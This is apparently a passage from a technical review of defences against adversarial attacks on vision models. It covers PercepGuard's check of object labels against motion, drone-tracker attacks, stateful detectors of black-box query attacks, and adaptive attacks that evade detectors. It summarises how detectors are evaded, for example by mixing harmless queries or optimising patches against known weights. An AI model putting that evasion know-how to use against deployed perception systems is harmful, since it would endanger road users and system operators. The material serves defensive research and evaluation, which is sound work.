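Suppose a car with a camera drives at 36 km/h past a pedestrian standing on the right-hand pavement, and an attack makes the object detector label the pedestrian "car". At five frames a second, the camera gets 2 metres closer between frames. The boxes might look like this, measured as fractions of a square image, with made-up probabilities from the LSTM:

| Frame | Distance | Centre $x$ | Height | Width | "Person" | "Car" |
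|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 m | 0.68 | 0.100 | 0.040 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 18 m | 0.70 | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 16 m | 0.72 | 0.125 | 0.050 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 14 m | 0.75 | 0.143 | 0.057 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 12 m | 0.79 | 0.167 | 0.067 | 0.88 | 0.06 |

If the minimum is five frames, PercepGuard compares the LSTM's label with the object detector's label at the fifth frame. The LSTM's label is "person" and the detector's is "car", so PercepGuard raises the alarm.

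A parked car in the same place would drift and grow in the same way, but its box would be about as wide as it is high, or wider. A car driving ahead at the same speed would stay in the same position and keep the same size. The LSTM needs both shape and movement to distinguish these cases.

### Why it needs no examples of attacks

PercepGuard's LSTM trains on ordinary tracks, each labeled with its true class, and learns only to predict the class from the track. Comparing that prediction with the object detector's label then separates attacked tracks from nominal ones. The autoencoder that Cai and colleagues built for a braking car also trained on nominal data alone, but it needed a threshold for how large an error counts as strange. PercepGuard's basic version needs no threshold, though it does need training tracks labeled by class.

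The cause of the false label therefore does not matter. A sticker, a projector or sound waves aimed at the camera's stabiliser all lead to the same mismatch, and so does a photograph of a person on a screen, even though it involves no adversarial optimisation.

However, any mismatch raises the alarm, whether the LSTM or the object detector is wrong. Man and colleagues equate the false alarm rate with the LSTM's error rate on nominal tracks. This seems to leave out the object detector's mistakes, which would also produce a mismatch without an attacker. An alarm caused by such a mistake may be useful because the label is wrong, but it isn't evidence of an attack.

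### Where the 99% and the 5% come from

Later work cites PercepGuard as detecting 99% of attacks with a 5% false alarm rate. The paper's abstract gives these figures for adaptive attacks, but the two figures come from different experiments.

The 5% comes from BDD100K, a collection of dashcam videos from the United States. Man and colleagues used about 5,000 objects from five classes (bikes, buses, cars, pedestrians and trucks). They trained the LSTM on hand-drawn boxes but tested it on boxes from YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, because in a car it would have to work with a detector's boxes. The LSTM named the right class for 95% of the test tracks. At one false alarm for every twenty objects, a car on a busy street would usually have at least one.

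Accuracy levelled off at four or five frames. Man and colleagues equate this to 0.17 seconds by assuming 30 frames a second, but their videos had five frames a second, so five frames span 0.8 seconds. At 30 frames a second, an object's box moves much less between frames, and an LSTM trained on the slower videos might not recognise the motion.

The attacks on BDD100K tried to turn "car" into "person" with a patch on the car, optimised in up to 1,000 steps. There was no perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ for each pixel, since a screen or a sticker can show any colour. The limit was the size of the patch, in an image of 416 by 416 pixels. The adaptive attacker also knew the LSTM's weights and tried to make its answer "person" too:

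| Patch (pixels) | Detection rate, attacker ignores PercepGuard | Detection rate, adaptive attack | Adaptive attempts that succeeded undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 99.6% | 98.7% | 0.9% |
| 40 × 40 | 100% | 90.3% | 7.8% |
| 60 × 60 | 100% | 85.7% | 12.6% |

The last column is lower than the share of missed attacks because some attempts never changed the object detector's label. The largest patch is big enough to hide the back of most cars in the videos.

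The patch can change the shape of the box, but it cannot move the car. If the camera car follows another car at a steady distance, the box stays in the middle of the picture, and the attacker only has to make it narrow. A narrow box in the middle could also be a real pedestrian crossing in front of a stationary camera. The boxes alone do not show whether the camera car is stationary, so Man and colleagues added its speed, and the other object's speed relative to it, to the LSTM's input at each step. With those speeds, a "pedestrian" label on something that stays just ahead of a car at 30 miles an hour is easy to recognise as false.

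This test used Carla, a driving simulator, because it required speed data. With the 60-pixel patch, PercepGuard detected 99.4% of adaptive attacks, which is the 99% reported in the abstract, but its false alarm rate on Carla was about 8%. On BDD100K, it detected 86% of adaptive attacks with the largest patch, and its false alarm rate was 5%.

Man and colleagues credit the speed data with the rise from 86% to 99%. That explanation is plausible, but the data set changed as well. Carla's objects fell into only three classes (vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signs), which may be harder to confuse than the five from BDD100K. Better support comes from a test in which the attacker falsified the speed data too:

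| Sensors the attacker controls | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Camera | 99.4% |
| Camera and lidar (relative speed) | 97.9% |
| Camera and speed sensor (own speed) | 85.3% |
| All three | 72.7% |

The car's own speed matters far more than the relative speed, probably because the LSTM can already infer the relative speed from the growth of the box.

Without speed data, PercepGuard also depends on the attacker being able to alter only a small part of the image. Man and colleagues simulated a projector that could alter more than half of all pixels, covering everything in view except the sky, and the detection rate on BDD100K fell to 42%. The rate on Carla, where PercepGuard had speed data, was 97%.

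A trained LSTM may not work well in a new place. One trained on Carla and tested on BDD100K had a false alarm rate of 17%. Man and colleagues also advise against training on American videos for use in Britain, where the pavement nearest the car is on the other side.

*Fight Fire with Fire* ran an outside test of the kind of attack PercepGuard was built for. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) made 147 BDD100K tracks in which YOLOv3 labelled cars as pedestrians, and reports an F1 score of 0.781 for PercepGuard. The F1 score combines missed attacks and false alarms in one number:

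$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of attacks caught, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of attacks missed. With equal numbers of attacked and nominal tracks, a detection rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 5% would give a score of 0.97. The lower score could mean that PercepGuard did worse than in its developers' tests, or only that the test contained many more nominal tracks than attacked ones. The lower score also comes from a paper promoting a rival defence, which scored 0.812 to 0.834.

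### A screen on a moving truck

Man and colleagues also tested the attack with real vehicles, which few studies of recurrent detectors have done. They mounted a 40-inch screen on the back of a pickup truck and followed it in a car with a dashcam. In other runs, a projector on the following car's dashboard cast the pattern onto the truck. They drove in a campus parking garage by day and night, but on a campus street only at night, because daylight would have washed out the screen and the projection. The LSTM came from the Carla simulations and used the car's speed.

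PercepGuard flagged 43 of 45 attacks, which is the 96% reported in the abstract. With so few attacks, the true rate could be from about 85% to 99%, and the paper reports no false alarm rate for these drives. In both misses, the screen showed a picture of a person while the two vehicles moved at 2 miles an hour, a normal speed for a pedestrian.

The attacks also included adaptive patches, and PercepGuard caught all of those that fooled the object detector. However, a 40-inch screen seen from 5 metres is equivalent to the smallest patch in the simulations, which rarely got past PercepGuard either. Man and colleagues estimate that showing the 60-pixel patch would take a screen of at least 120 inches, costing perhaps $40,000. They also found that the adaptive patches made the boxes jump about more on the road than in simulation, so the attacker had less control over the boxes.

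### Do several frames help?

A single frame may not show whether a box labelled "person" in the middle of the picture contains somebody crossing the road or a mislabelled car ahead. To test whether motion helps, Man and colleagues compared PercepGuard with two detectors that process each frame separately. NIC looks for unusual activations in the layers of an image classifier, and SCEME checks whether an object fits the other objects and the background in its frame. To get one result per track from these detectors, the researchers used either the share of frames flagged or the longest run of flagged frames.

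PercepGuard did better than both NIC and SCEME, catching 98% of attacks with 5% false alarms on a second object detector, Faster R-CNN. The comparison with NIC means little, because NIC was designed for image classifiers and the patches had been optimised against an object detector. SCEME was a much closer competitor, but its results varied with the number of objects in the scene, while PercepGuard's hardly did.

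These detectors differ from PercepGuard in both what they measure and how many frames they use, so comparing them does not isolate the value of motion. Man and colleagues came closer to isolating it by giving an LSTM SCEME's description of each object over five frames. The LSTM caught 98% of 200 attacks with 3% false alarms. A direct test would compare an LSTM that reads a sequence of boxes with an ordinary network that reads a single box, since the box's shape alone may separate most pedestrians from most cars.

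### Checking how a body moves

A bounding box reveals little about what is inside it. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to an object's parts, which for a person are the joints. A separate program locates the joints in every frame, and an LSTM checks whether the series of poses is consistent with a human body. An umbrella or a screen that a tracker mistakes for a person has no joints that move as a person's do.

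VOGUES also compares the tracker's box with a box from a separate object detector. It raises an alarm if the area the boxes share is less than half the total area they cover, or if the LSTM's score is low. Muller and colleagues report a detection rate of 98.4% and say that adaptive attacks needed perturbations 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on trackers.

### A true label in a false position

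The strongest evidence against both detectors comes from attacks on drones that follow a person. Such a drone keeps its distance by holding the person's box at a constant size. Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, used a patterned umbrella to make the tracker's box too small, so that the drone flew dangerously close. They then made a version of the attack that kept the box's motion plausible. The detection rates below are for PercepGuard's published LSTM, which read the last ten boxes and raised an alarm if its answer was anything but "pedestrian":

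| Tracker | No attack | Original attack | Attack with plausible motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixFormer | 2.6% | 78.0% | 2.2% |
| SiamRPN with AlexNet | 0.0% | 41.2% | 4.9% |
| SiamRPN with ResNet | 0.0% | 55.2% | 0.0% |
| SiamRPN with MobileNet | 0.0% | 68.2% | 4.2% |
| Average | 0.7% | 60.7% | 2.8% |

Xie and colleagues point out that the 2.8% detection rate is below the 5% false alarm rate from PercepGuard's own tests. It is above the 0.7% false alarm rate in this test, which was lower because following one person is simpler than watching a street. The difference hardly matters in practice, because the LSTM missed 97% of the attacks.

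The PercepGuard paper had argued that evading the check would make an attack much harder. But here, evading it with plausible motion made the attack slightly weaker against two of the four trackers and stronger against the other two.

The test differs from the one PercepGuard was designed for. The victim was a tracker that follows one chosen object, and the attack never produced a false label. The drone was following a person, whom the LSTM correctly classified as a pedestrian. The box was the wrong size, but a small box that moves smoothly fits a pedestrian who is further away. The detection rates also come from six recorded videos with the pattern added by software, although Xie and colleagues showed in separate experiments that printed umbrellas work against real drones.

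A second study supports the same conclusion. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) shifted bounding boxes slightly so that a self-driving car would mispredict where another road user was going. PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 attacked scenes.

An experiment by Man and colleagues helps explain both failures. They altered the boxes of 181 tracks to find the smallest change that would make the LSTM output a different class. In more than 87% of the tracks, the altered boxes overlapped the originals by half or less. Man and colleagues present this as a strength, since an attacker who wants a false label has to distort the boxes heavily. But it also means that the detector is unlikely to catch an attacker who can do harm with a smaller shift.

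VOGUES did better against the drone attack, but not well enough to be useful. Its LSTM had not been released, so Xie and colleagues trained a new one on poses from videos of human actions. The rebuilt detector flagged 88.8% of the original attacks and 52.4% of those adapted to it, compared with 3.7% of frames without an umbrella. However, it also flagged 66.3% when the person carried a plain umbrella, a higher rate than for the adapted attacks.

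### Correcting the label as well

*Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) keeps the comparison between looks and motion but replaces the recurrent network with a small transformer. Its motion signal has nine numbers for each frame: an object's position on the ground, its three dimensions, and its speed and acceleration in two directions. It treats smooth movement and rapid jitter separately, because attacks tend to make boxes tremble. The network produces one set of class probabilities from appearance, $P^{vis}$, and another from motion, $P^{kin}$, and measures their disagreement by adding the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions:

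$$E_t = D_{KL}(P_t^{kin} \,\|\, P_t^{vis}) + D_{KL}(P_t^{vis} \,\|\, P_t^{kin})$$

Suppose a pedestrian's motion gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.7 and "car" 0.3. If the appearance gives 0.8 and 0.2, then $E_t$ is 0.05, which is typical of nominal tracks in the study. If an attack changes the appearance probabilities to 0.3 and 0.7, $E_t$ rises to 0.68. When $E_t$ is above a threshold of 0.2, the system replaces the label from appearance with the one from motion, which here is "pedestrian". PercepGuard only raises an alarm and leaves the response to the vehicle.

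On nuScenes, another driving dataset, this restored the correct label for 92.1% of objects mislabelled under attack. The figure fell to 72.4% against an attacker who knew the whole defence. Unlike PercepGuard, the network was trained partly on attacked examples, and it detected attacks less accurately without them. The developers chose the threshold to keep false alarms below 5%, but hard braking can briefly push $E_t$ over it.

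These results cover only attacks that cause false labels, so they don't show whether the transformer would detect a correctly labelled object in the wrong place. Its attention to jitter might help against the drone attack, unless the attacker also kept the jitter low.

### Disguised boats

In PercepGuard, the label and the track come from the same camera, so one attack can falsify both. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) takes the motion from radar instead. It considers a port where cameras classify approaching vessels and an uncrewed boat carrying explosives could be disguised as an ordinary one. The disguise can lead to a false label without changing the speed that the radar measures.

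Reifschneider's method sets two limits for each class of vessel, one on its speed and one on how quickly it approaches the port. It uses no recurrent network or other learned model of the sequence. Since no recordings of real attacks were available, Reifschneider joined recorded approaches by ordinary boats to simulated final runs. The limit on approach speed caught 94% to 95% of boats labelled as recreational that headed straight in at 15 to 20 knots (28 to 37 km/h). The limit on speed caught about 12% of them, because many harmless pleasure boats travel that fast. Several statistical models of normal motion also did worse than the limit on approach speed, and the best of them caught about 80%.

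Using both limits gave false alarms for 4.9% of ordinary vessels overall but for 12.3% of recreational ones, the class an attacker would most plausibly imitate. Replacing the separate limits with one limit for all classes lowered the detection rate for the recreational boats by only 3 to 5 percentage points. In this test, the direct approach revealed most attacks, and the mismatch between label and motion added little.

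An attacker here can also change how the object really moves, which a patch on a car cannot do. A boat that approaches slowly enough stays below both limits. It then needs at least 31 minutes to cover the last six nautical miles, so the check still gives the defenders time to notice it in other ways.

### False labels that motion cannot expose

Some classes move too similarly for a detector to tell them apart by motion. Cars, buses and trucks have similar tracks, though Man and colleagues argue that confusing them matters little for safety. Confusing traffic signs is more serious. Stop signs and speed limit signs are both fixed to poles, so their boxes grow and drift in the same way as a car passes. The well-known attack that uses stickers to make a stop sign look like another sign would leave the track unchanged, and all signs belong to a single class in PercepGuard's simulated data. PercepGuard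 could expose a stop sign shown on the back of a moving truck, because real signs don't travel. The 2026 transformer had the most difficulty with bicycles and pedestrians, which naturally move irregularly.

A track may also be too short, or the object too slow, for its motion to be informative. An object has hardly any history in its first few frames, and cars in a traffic jam move at walking pace, as they did in both misses on the road.

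If an attack hides a pedestrian from the object detector, PercepGuard has no label or boxes to compare. Man and colleagues suggest checking the camera against another sensor, such as lidar, and Sahu and colleagues compare cameras whose views overlap. In some settings, an attack may be more likely to hide an object than to change its label. In Reifschneider's tests on images of boats, adversarial patches hid the boat from the object detector in up to 29% of attempts, but in 420 attempts they never changed a hostile boat's label to a harmless one. The port's radar would still detect a hidden boat, and a radar track with no matching object in the camera image is enough to raise an alarm.

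## Can an iterative attack be recognised from its queries?

An attacker without a classifier's weights can build an adversarial input by sending the classifier many slightly different images. The operator receives every image and can look for the attack while it is under way. Two recent detectors catch nearly all attacks not designed to evade them, after 20 to 45 queries on average. The main difficulty is that ordinary users also send series of similar images, such as video frames. None of the detectors described here is recurrent, and there seems to be no good test of a recurrent network on image queries.

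### Why the attack needs so many queries

The usual setting is an online service that returns a label for each image, sometimes with a probability for every class (the soft labels). Without the weights, the attacker has to estimate the gradient that BIM and PGD compute. One method, called NES, adds random noise $u_j$ to the current image, then subtracts the same noise, and compares the two scores:

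$$\nabla F(x) \approx \frac{1}{2sn}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[F(x + s u_j) - F(x - s u_j)\big]\,u_j$$

Here $F$ is the score of one class and $s$ sets the size of the noise. If adding the noise gives "car" a score of 0.94 and subtracting it gives 0.96, moving in the direction of the noise makes "car" less likely. The attacker averages many such comparisons, takes one step and starts again. In *Mind the Gap*, Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025) report that HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only labels, uses 96% of its queries to estimate gradients.

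In *Query Provenance Analysis for Robust and Efficient Query-based Black-box Attack Defense*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how many queries six attacks needed against undefended classifiers. The averages ranged from 167 to 2,620 on CIFAR-10 and from 346 to 15,425 on ImageNet.

### An attack and a camera side by side

Suppose a service labels a customer's first image "car". The table shows made-up values for three customers. "Change" is the average difference per pixel from the previous query, on a scale from 0 to 255, and "score" is the probability of "car".

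| Query | Attack: change | Attack: score | Fixed camera: change | Fixed camera: score | Unrelated photos: change | Unrelated photos: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.95 | – | 0.93 | – | 0.95 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.94 | 3 | 0.95 | 71 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.91 | 2 | 0.95 | 64 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.88 | 4 | 0.94 | 80 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.83 | 3 | 0.92 | 58 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.79 | 2 | 0.93 | 75 | 0.02 |
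| 7 | 3 | 0.72 | 3 | 0.94 | 69 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.62 | 3 | 0.92 | 77 | 0.01 |

The changes distinguish the attack from the unrelated photographs but not from the camera. The scores distinguish it from the camera because they drift downwards during the attack and only fluctuate in ordinary use. In a real attack, the scores drift less smoothly because most of the queries carry random noise.

### Stateful detection

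*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) introduced the idea of watching for similar queries. Its detector is stateful because it keeps a record of earlier queries, whereas a stateless detector examines each image alone.

The detector stores each customer's recent queries in a buffer. It does not compare pixels directly, because rotating an image slightly changes many pixels and would let an attacker escape. Instead, a neural network $E$ encodes each image as a shorter list of numbers. It learns from pairs of similar images ($x_i$, $x_p$) and pairs of dissimilar ones ($x_j$, $x_n$) by minimising

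$$L = \lVert E(x_i) - E(x_p)\rVert^2 + \max\big(0,\; m^2 - \lVert E(x_j) - E(x_n)\rVert^2\big)$$

With a margin of $m = 1$, a similar pair at a distance of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the loss. A dissimilar pair adds 0.64 at a distance of 0.6 and nothing at distances above 1. Training therefore pulls similar images together and pushes dissimilar ones apart.

For each new query, the detector averages the distances to its $k$ nearest neighbours in the buffer and raises an alarm if the average is below a threshold. The operator then cancels the account, perhaps after a random delay so that the attacker can't tell which query triggered the alarm. Chen and colleagues measure success by the number of accounts an attacker would need.

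Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training images would raise an alarm if they arrived in random order. At that rate, a customer who sends 10,000 harmless images would cause about ten alarms, and one alarm is enough to lose the account. They acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate. Their method also can't detect attacks prepared on a substitute model, so they combine it with a classifier trained to resist such attacks.

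*Blacklight* (2020) compares each query with those from all customers, so opening several accounts does not hide an attack. It reduces each image to a set of short codes, computed from randomised samples of its pixels, and counts how many match those of an earlier image. PIHA, a later detector, also matches codes but computes them from visual features. Attackers have since adapted to these checks by keeping their queries just far enough apart to avoid a match. The detectors in the rest of this section therefore also examine the order of the queries.

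### Linking each query to an earlier one

Li and colleagues' Query Provenance Analysis links each new query to the most similar earlier one, unless the similarity is below a threshold set from ordinary images. An attack produces a large, branching graph because the attacker sends many noisy versions of each intermediate image before moving on to the next. Ordinary queries mostly stay unlinked or form small, irregular groups.

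Each group's anomaly score is the sum of the similarities along its links. Suppose 20 attack queries form a group with 19 links, each with a similarity of 0.4, and two benign photographs of the same building have a similarity of 0.6. A detector that flags any similarity above 0.5 would flag the photographs and miss the attack. Summing the similarities instead gives the attack a score of 7.6 and the photographs a score of 0.6.

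A statistical outlier test picks out groups with unusually high scores. A graph neural network, which processes points and the links between them, then tests whether each of these groups has the shape of an attack. The links have no direction, so the order of queries matters only because a new query can link to earlier queries but not to later ones.

Li and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10, ImageNet and photographs of faces (CelebA-HQ). Only 1% of the queries came from attacks, which makes this a harder test of mixed traffic than most. These are averages over six attacks, with the digits left out for PIHA because it needs colour:

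| Detector | Attack queries caught | Alarms that were real | False alarm rate | Queries before detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | 71% | 77% | 0.77% | 5.1 |
| PIHA | 77% | 81% | 0.17% | 5.0 |
| Query Provenance Analysis | 96% | 98% | 0.04% | 20.2 |

The new method was slower to react because it waits until a group has more than 15 queries, but that delay matters little if the attack needs hundreds. The method's weakest results were on CIFAR-10, where it detected 76% of the queries from the QEBA attack and 81% of those from the SurFree attack.

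The graph's shape contributes a lot to detection. When Li and colleagues removed the graph neural network and tested against HopSkipJump, the average false alarm rate rose from practically zero to 5.3%, and only 37% of alarms were for real attacks.

Attacks may be much rarer on a real service than in this test. If one query in 10,000 came from an attack and the method kept its average rates, about one alarm in five would be correct.

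### The angle between successive changes

Park and colleagues ignore how similar the images are and look at the direction in which they change. From three successive queries, their detector computes two changes and the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\delta_i = x_i - x_{i-1}, \qquad DS_i = \frac{\delta_{i-1}\cdot\delta_i}{\lVert\delta_{i-1}\rVert\,\lVert\delta_i\rVert}$$

They call this value Delta Similarity. During gradient estimation, the queries are $x+u_1$, $x+u_2$ and $x+u_3$, where $x$ is the current image and each $u$ is fresh noise. The image cancels out, leaving the changes $u_2-u_1$ and $u_3-u_2$. Random vectors with thousands of entries are almost exactly at right angles and have nearly the same length $\ell$, so

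$$DS \approx \frac{-\ell^2}{\sqrt2\,\ell\cdot\sqrt2\,\ell} = -0.5$$

NES adds and subtracts the same noise, so its successive changes are $-2u_1$ and $u_2+u_1$, whose cosine is −0.71. Similar algebra suggests an average near −0.5 for unrelated photographs too. But photographs differ much less regularly than random noise, so their values scatter widely, while an attack's values cluster at a few points.

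The detector sorts the last 256 angles into a 201-bin histogram, and a six-layer feed-forward network classifies the histogram. Each angle is meaningful only if its three successive queries are kept in order, but the histogram discards the order of the angles themselves.

Park and colleagues trained the detector on CIFAR-10 and tested it on attacks against two classifiers, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet. It detected at least 99.4% of the checked points in every attack. On CIFAR-10 it also detected QEBA and SurFree, which were not in its training data, every time. The false alarm rates varied much more:

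| Harmless images | Blacklight | PIHA | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 0.16% | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| Street scenes from a car | 2.17% | 1.43% | 0% |
| Infrared images from the air | 16.92% | – | 1.29% |
| Heads in successive film frames | 25.47% | 26.19% | 17.99% |

All three detectors do poorly on film frames. Even the lowest rate, 18%, would make the detector unusable for a customer who uploads video like this.

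Mixing in harmless images also makes attacks harder to detect. The detector still caught every attack with up to 1.5 harmless images per attack query, and about 80% with two. With ten, it caught almost none. In that test, the attacker sent 100 harmless images for every 10 attack queries, so if each group of 10 attack queries stayed together, only 8 of every 110 angles came from three attack queries in a row.

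To fix this, Park and colleagues added a filter that compares the outlines in each image with those in the last 100 queries and discards images that resemble none of them. With ten harmless images per attack query, the detection rate rose to between 99.2% and 99.95%. But if only 1% of queries were attacks, a random run of 100 queries would contain no attack query 37% of the time. The filter could then discard many attack queries unless it kept a longer record or a separate one for each customer.

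### Testing the scores for drift

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity Approximations* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) uses the drift in the scores. The method first groups similar queries, which removes most of the unrelated images mixed in with an attack. In each group, it then takes the first image's label and tracks that label's score through the later queries. The operator always has these scores, even if the customer sees only labels.

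The Ljung–Box test checks whether a series is correlated with earlier values of itself:

$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{\hat\rho_k^{\,2}}{n-k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of queries, and $\hat\rho_k$ is the correlation between scores $k$ queries apart. A large $Q$ gives a small p-value, meaning that a pattern this strong would rarely arise by chance.

In the table of three customers, the attack's scores have a correlation of 0.57 between neighbouring queries. With $h = 1$, this gives $Q = 3.8$ and a p-value of 0.052. The camera's correlation is 0.13, with $Q = 0.18$ and a p-value of 0.67. Eight queries are too few to raise an alarm with confidence, but the attack's correlation over 15 queries would give $Q = 6.0$ and a p-value of 0.014.

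Lee and colleagues' test raises an alarm if the p-value is below 0.025, and it requires at least 15 queries. They chose these settings using one attack, Square. At this threshold, the test caught all the attack series and flagged 2% of the harmless ones. At a stricter threshold of 0.01, it caught only 52% of the attack series.

They then hid the first 50 queries of each attack among 5,000 photographs and 2,000 camera stills. Averaged over five attacks, the method caught 100% of the attack queries on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, to the nearest percent. It needed about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. The reported false positive rates were 0% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet, compared with 31% and 42% for Blacklight at its standard settings. But the paper defines this rate both as the share of harmless queries flagged and as the share of flagged queries that were harmless, so the 6%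 is hard to compare with other false positive rates.

In another experiment, which used whole series of 50 queries, the method flagged all 100 attacks and none of the 300 harmless series. The harmless series were 100 each of random photographs, noisy copies of one image and successive camera stills. The results were the same with both classifiers. Blacklight flagged nearly all the series of camera stills.

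This is the best published evidence that the order of queries can distinguish an attack from a camera, but Lee and colleagues assume that the scores of harmless frames are independent of one another. That is reasonable for stills taken far apart. In continuous video, a car leaving the picture lowers the score of "car" over many frames, and the Ljung–Box test could mistake this for an attack. The mixed test could not reveal the problem, because Lee and colleagues had shuffled the stills. The test with successive stills is more relevant. It raised no false alarms in 100 camera series, but as with the 100 episodes of the braking car, the true false-alarm rate could still be up to 3.6%.

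### Recurrent networks on query streams

Of these researchers, only Li and colleagues discuss recurrent networks for this task. They accept that RNNs and LSTMs can capture the pattern of a query sequence, but call both unsuitable because of "long-running attacks", in which the attacker spreads queries over a long time. They report no experiment with either network. The two works they cite for the claim concern machine translation and long sequences in general, not attacks on classifiers.

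The objection is plausible for a network that reads the whole stream. If 1% of queries come from an attack, about 99 others arrive between one attack query and the next. An LSTM whose forget gate stays at 0.99 would keep only 37% of a query's trace after 100 steps, and almost nothing after 1,000. But an LSTM could instead read only one customer's queries, or one group of similar queries, as the Ljung–Box test does.

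Query Provenance Analysis also discards past queries, clearing its records every 24 hours. Li and colleagues calculate that an attacker sending about 20 queries a day would need 333 days, based on an average of 6,721 queries per attack. Some attacks need far fewer queries. SurFree took 167 on CIFAR-10, and the method needed 45 to detect it, so an attacker sending just under 45 a day would need about four days.

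A fair test would give an LSTM the score series that Lee and colleagues already collect and compare its results with those of the Ljung–Box test on the same groups. The data should include plenty of continuous video, where the existing detectors have the most room to improve. The Ljung–Box test responds to any strong correlation, whatever its cause. An LSTM trained on both attacks and video might learn to distinguish the score changes caused by an object leaving the picture from those caused by an attacker's repeated small steps.

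## What protection remains when the attacker knows the detector?

An attacker who knows about a detector can search for inputs that fool the classifier without raising an alarm. Researchers have defeated many detectors this way, including one that caught 99% of simpler attacks. The detector usually still forces the attacker to change the input more or spend longer preparing it. There is little evidence about recurrent detectors. PercepGuard, which compares an object's label with its motion, has been tested against informed attackers, with mixed results. Carrara and colleagues have not tested their layer detector against such attackers, nor have Hickling and colleagues tested their drone detector.

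### Why the unaware attacker sets an upper bound

Let $U(a)$ be the share of inputs on which an attack $a$ fools the classifier without raising an alarm. An unaware attacker uses some attack $a_0$. An informed attacker can choose from a set $A$ of attacks that includes $a_0$, so

$$\max_{a \in A} U(a) \;\ge\; U(a_0)$$

The protection measured against an unaware attacker is therefore an upper bound on the protection against an informed one. The inequality does not give the size of the gap. In PercepGuard's simulations with the largest patch, $U$ was zero for attackers who ignored the detector and 12.6% for those who took it into account.

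A recurrent detector's memory does not hide it from an informed attacker. Written out over its steps, or "unrolled", the detector is an ordinary chain of functions. Three steps of the earlier toy memory, $h_t = 0.8\,h_{t-1} + 0.2\,s_t$, give

$$h_3 = 0.512\,h_0 + 0.128\,s_1 + 0.16\,s_2 + 0.2\,s_3$$

The coefficients measure how much each frame contributes to the alarm. In an LSTM or a GRU they change with the input, but the chain rule still gives them, through the same calculation used in training. An attacker who has the weights can therefore include the detector's score in the attack objective, alongside the classifier's loss.

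Some signals, such as matching codes or boxes linked by a tracker, have no useful gradient. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) describe established ways around this, including attacks that need only a system's outputs. A missing gradient may slow an attacker, but it is not evidence that the detector is safe.

### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers and got past all of them. None was recurrent, but three used a second neural network trained to recognise adversarial images, as most recurrent detectors do. Detectors of this type were the least effective.

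One of the three detectors, by Metzen and colleagues, read the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier. It caught 99% of simple attacks such as FGSM. Against the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack, which also took no account of the detector, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, with a false alarm rate of 28%. An attack that used knowledge of the detector then defeated it completely. The average change to the image, measured as Euclidean distance, rose 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, but was still too small to see.

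The attacker didn't need to know the detector's exact weights. Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained a detector of this design on each half, and attacked one using only the other. On handwritten digits, 84% of the attacks built on one detector also fooled the other. Allowing 28% larger changes to the images raised the figure to 98%.

The detector that held up best ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flagged images on which the answers disagreed. Evading it on CIFAR-10 took a change about five times as large, though still invisible. The first informed attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial images. Carlini and Wagner then replaced their objective, which had proved hard to optimise, and succeeded in 98% of attempts, so stopping after the first attack would have overstated the detector's robustness.

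### Adaptive evaluation since then

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified. If the developers then modify the defence, they need to test it against a new attack. The paper also recommends running many attacks and judging each image by the one that works best on it. Suppose one attack evades a detector on images 1 to 50 out of 100 and another on images 41 to 80. Their separate success rates are 50% and 40%, but an attacker who can try both offline succeeds on 80% of the images.

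According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet when they examined thirteen such defences from three leading conferences, they could circumvent all of them using only known techniques. Many developers had reused an attack designed for another defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the sample is not random. They also don't claim that the ideas are worthless, only that the original tests did not support them.

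Detectors in particular did no better a year later. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Carlini and colleagues (2021) point out that fooling the classifier and fooling the detector can require conflicting changes to the input. Their attack therefore works on one goal at a time, and it reduced the accuracy of four recent detection defences to 0% without being detected once. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no defence yet combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

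### Does time help the defender?

Because a recurrent detector processes a sequence of inputs, it might still offer protection when the attacker knows how it works. The argument has three premises: the attacker must evade detection at every step, cannot see future frames, and has little time to compute.

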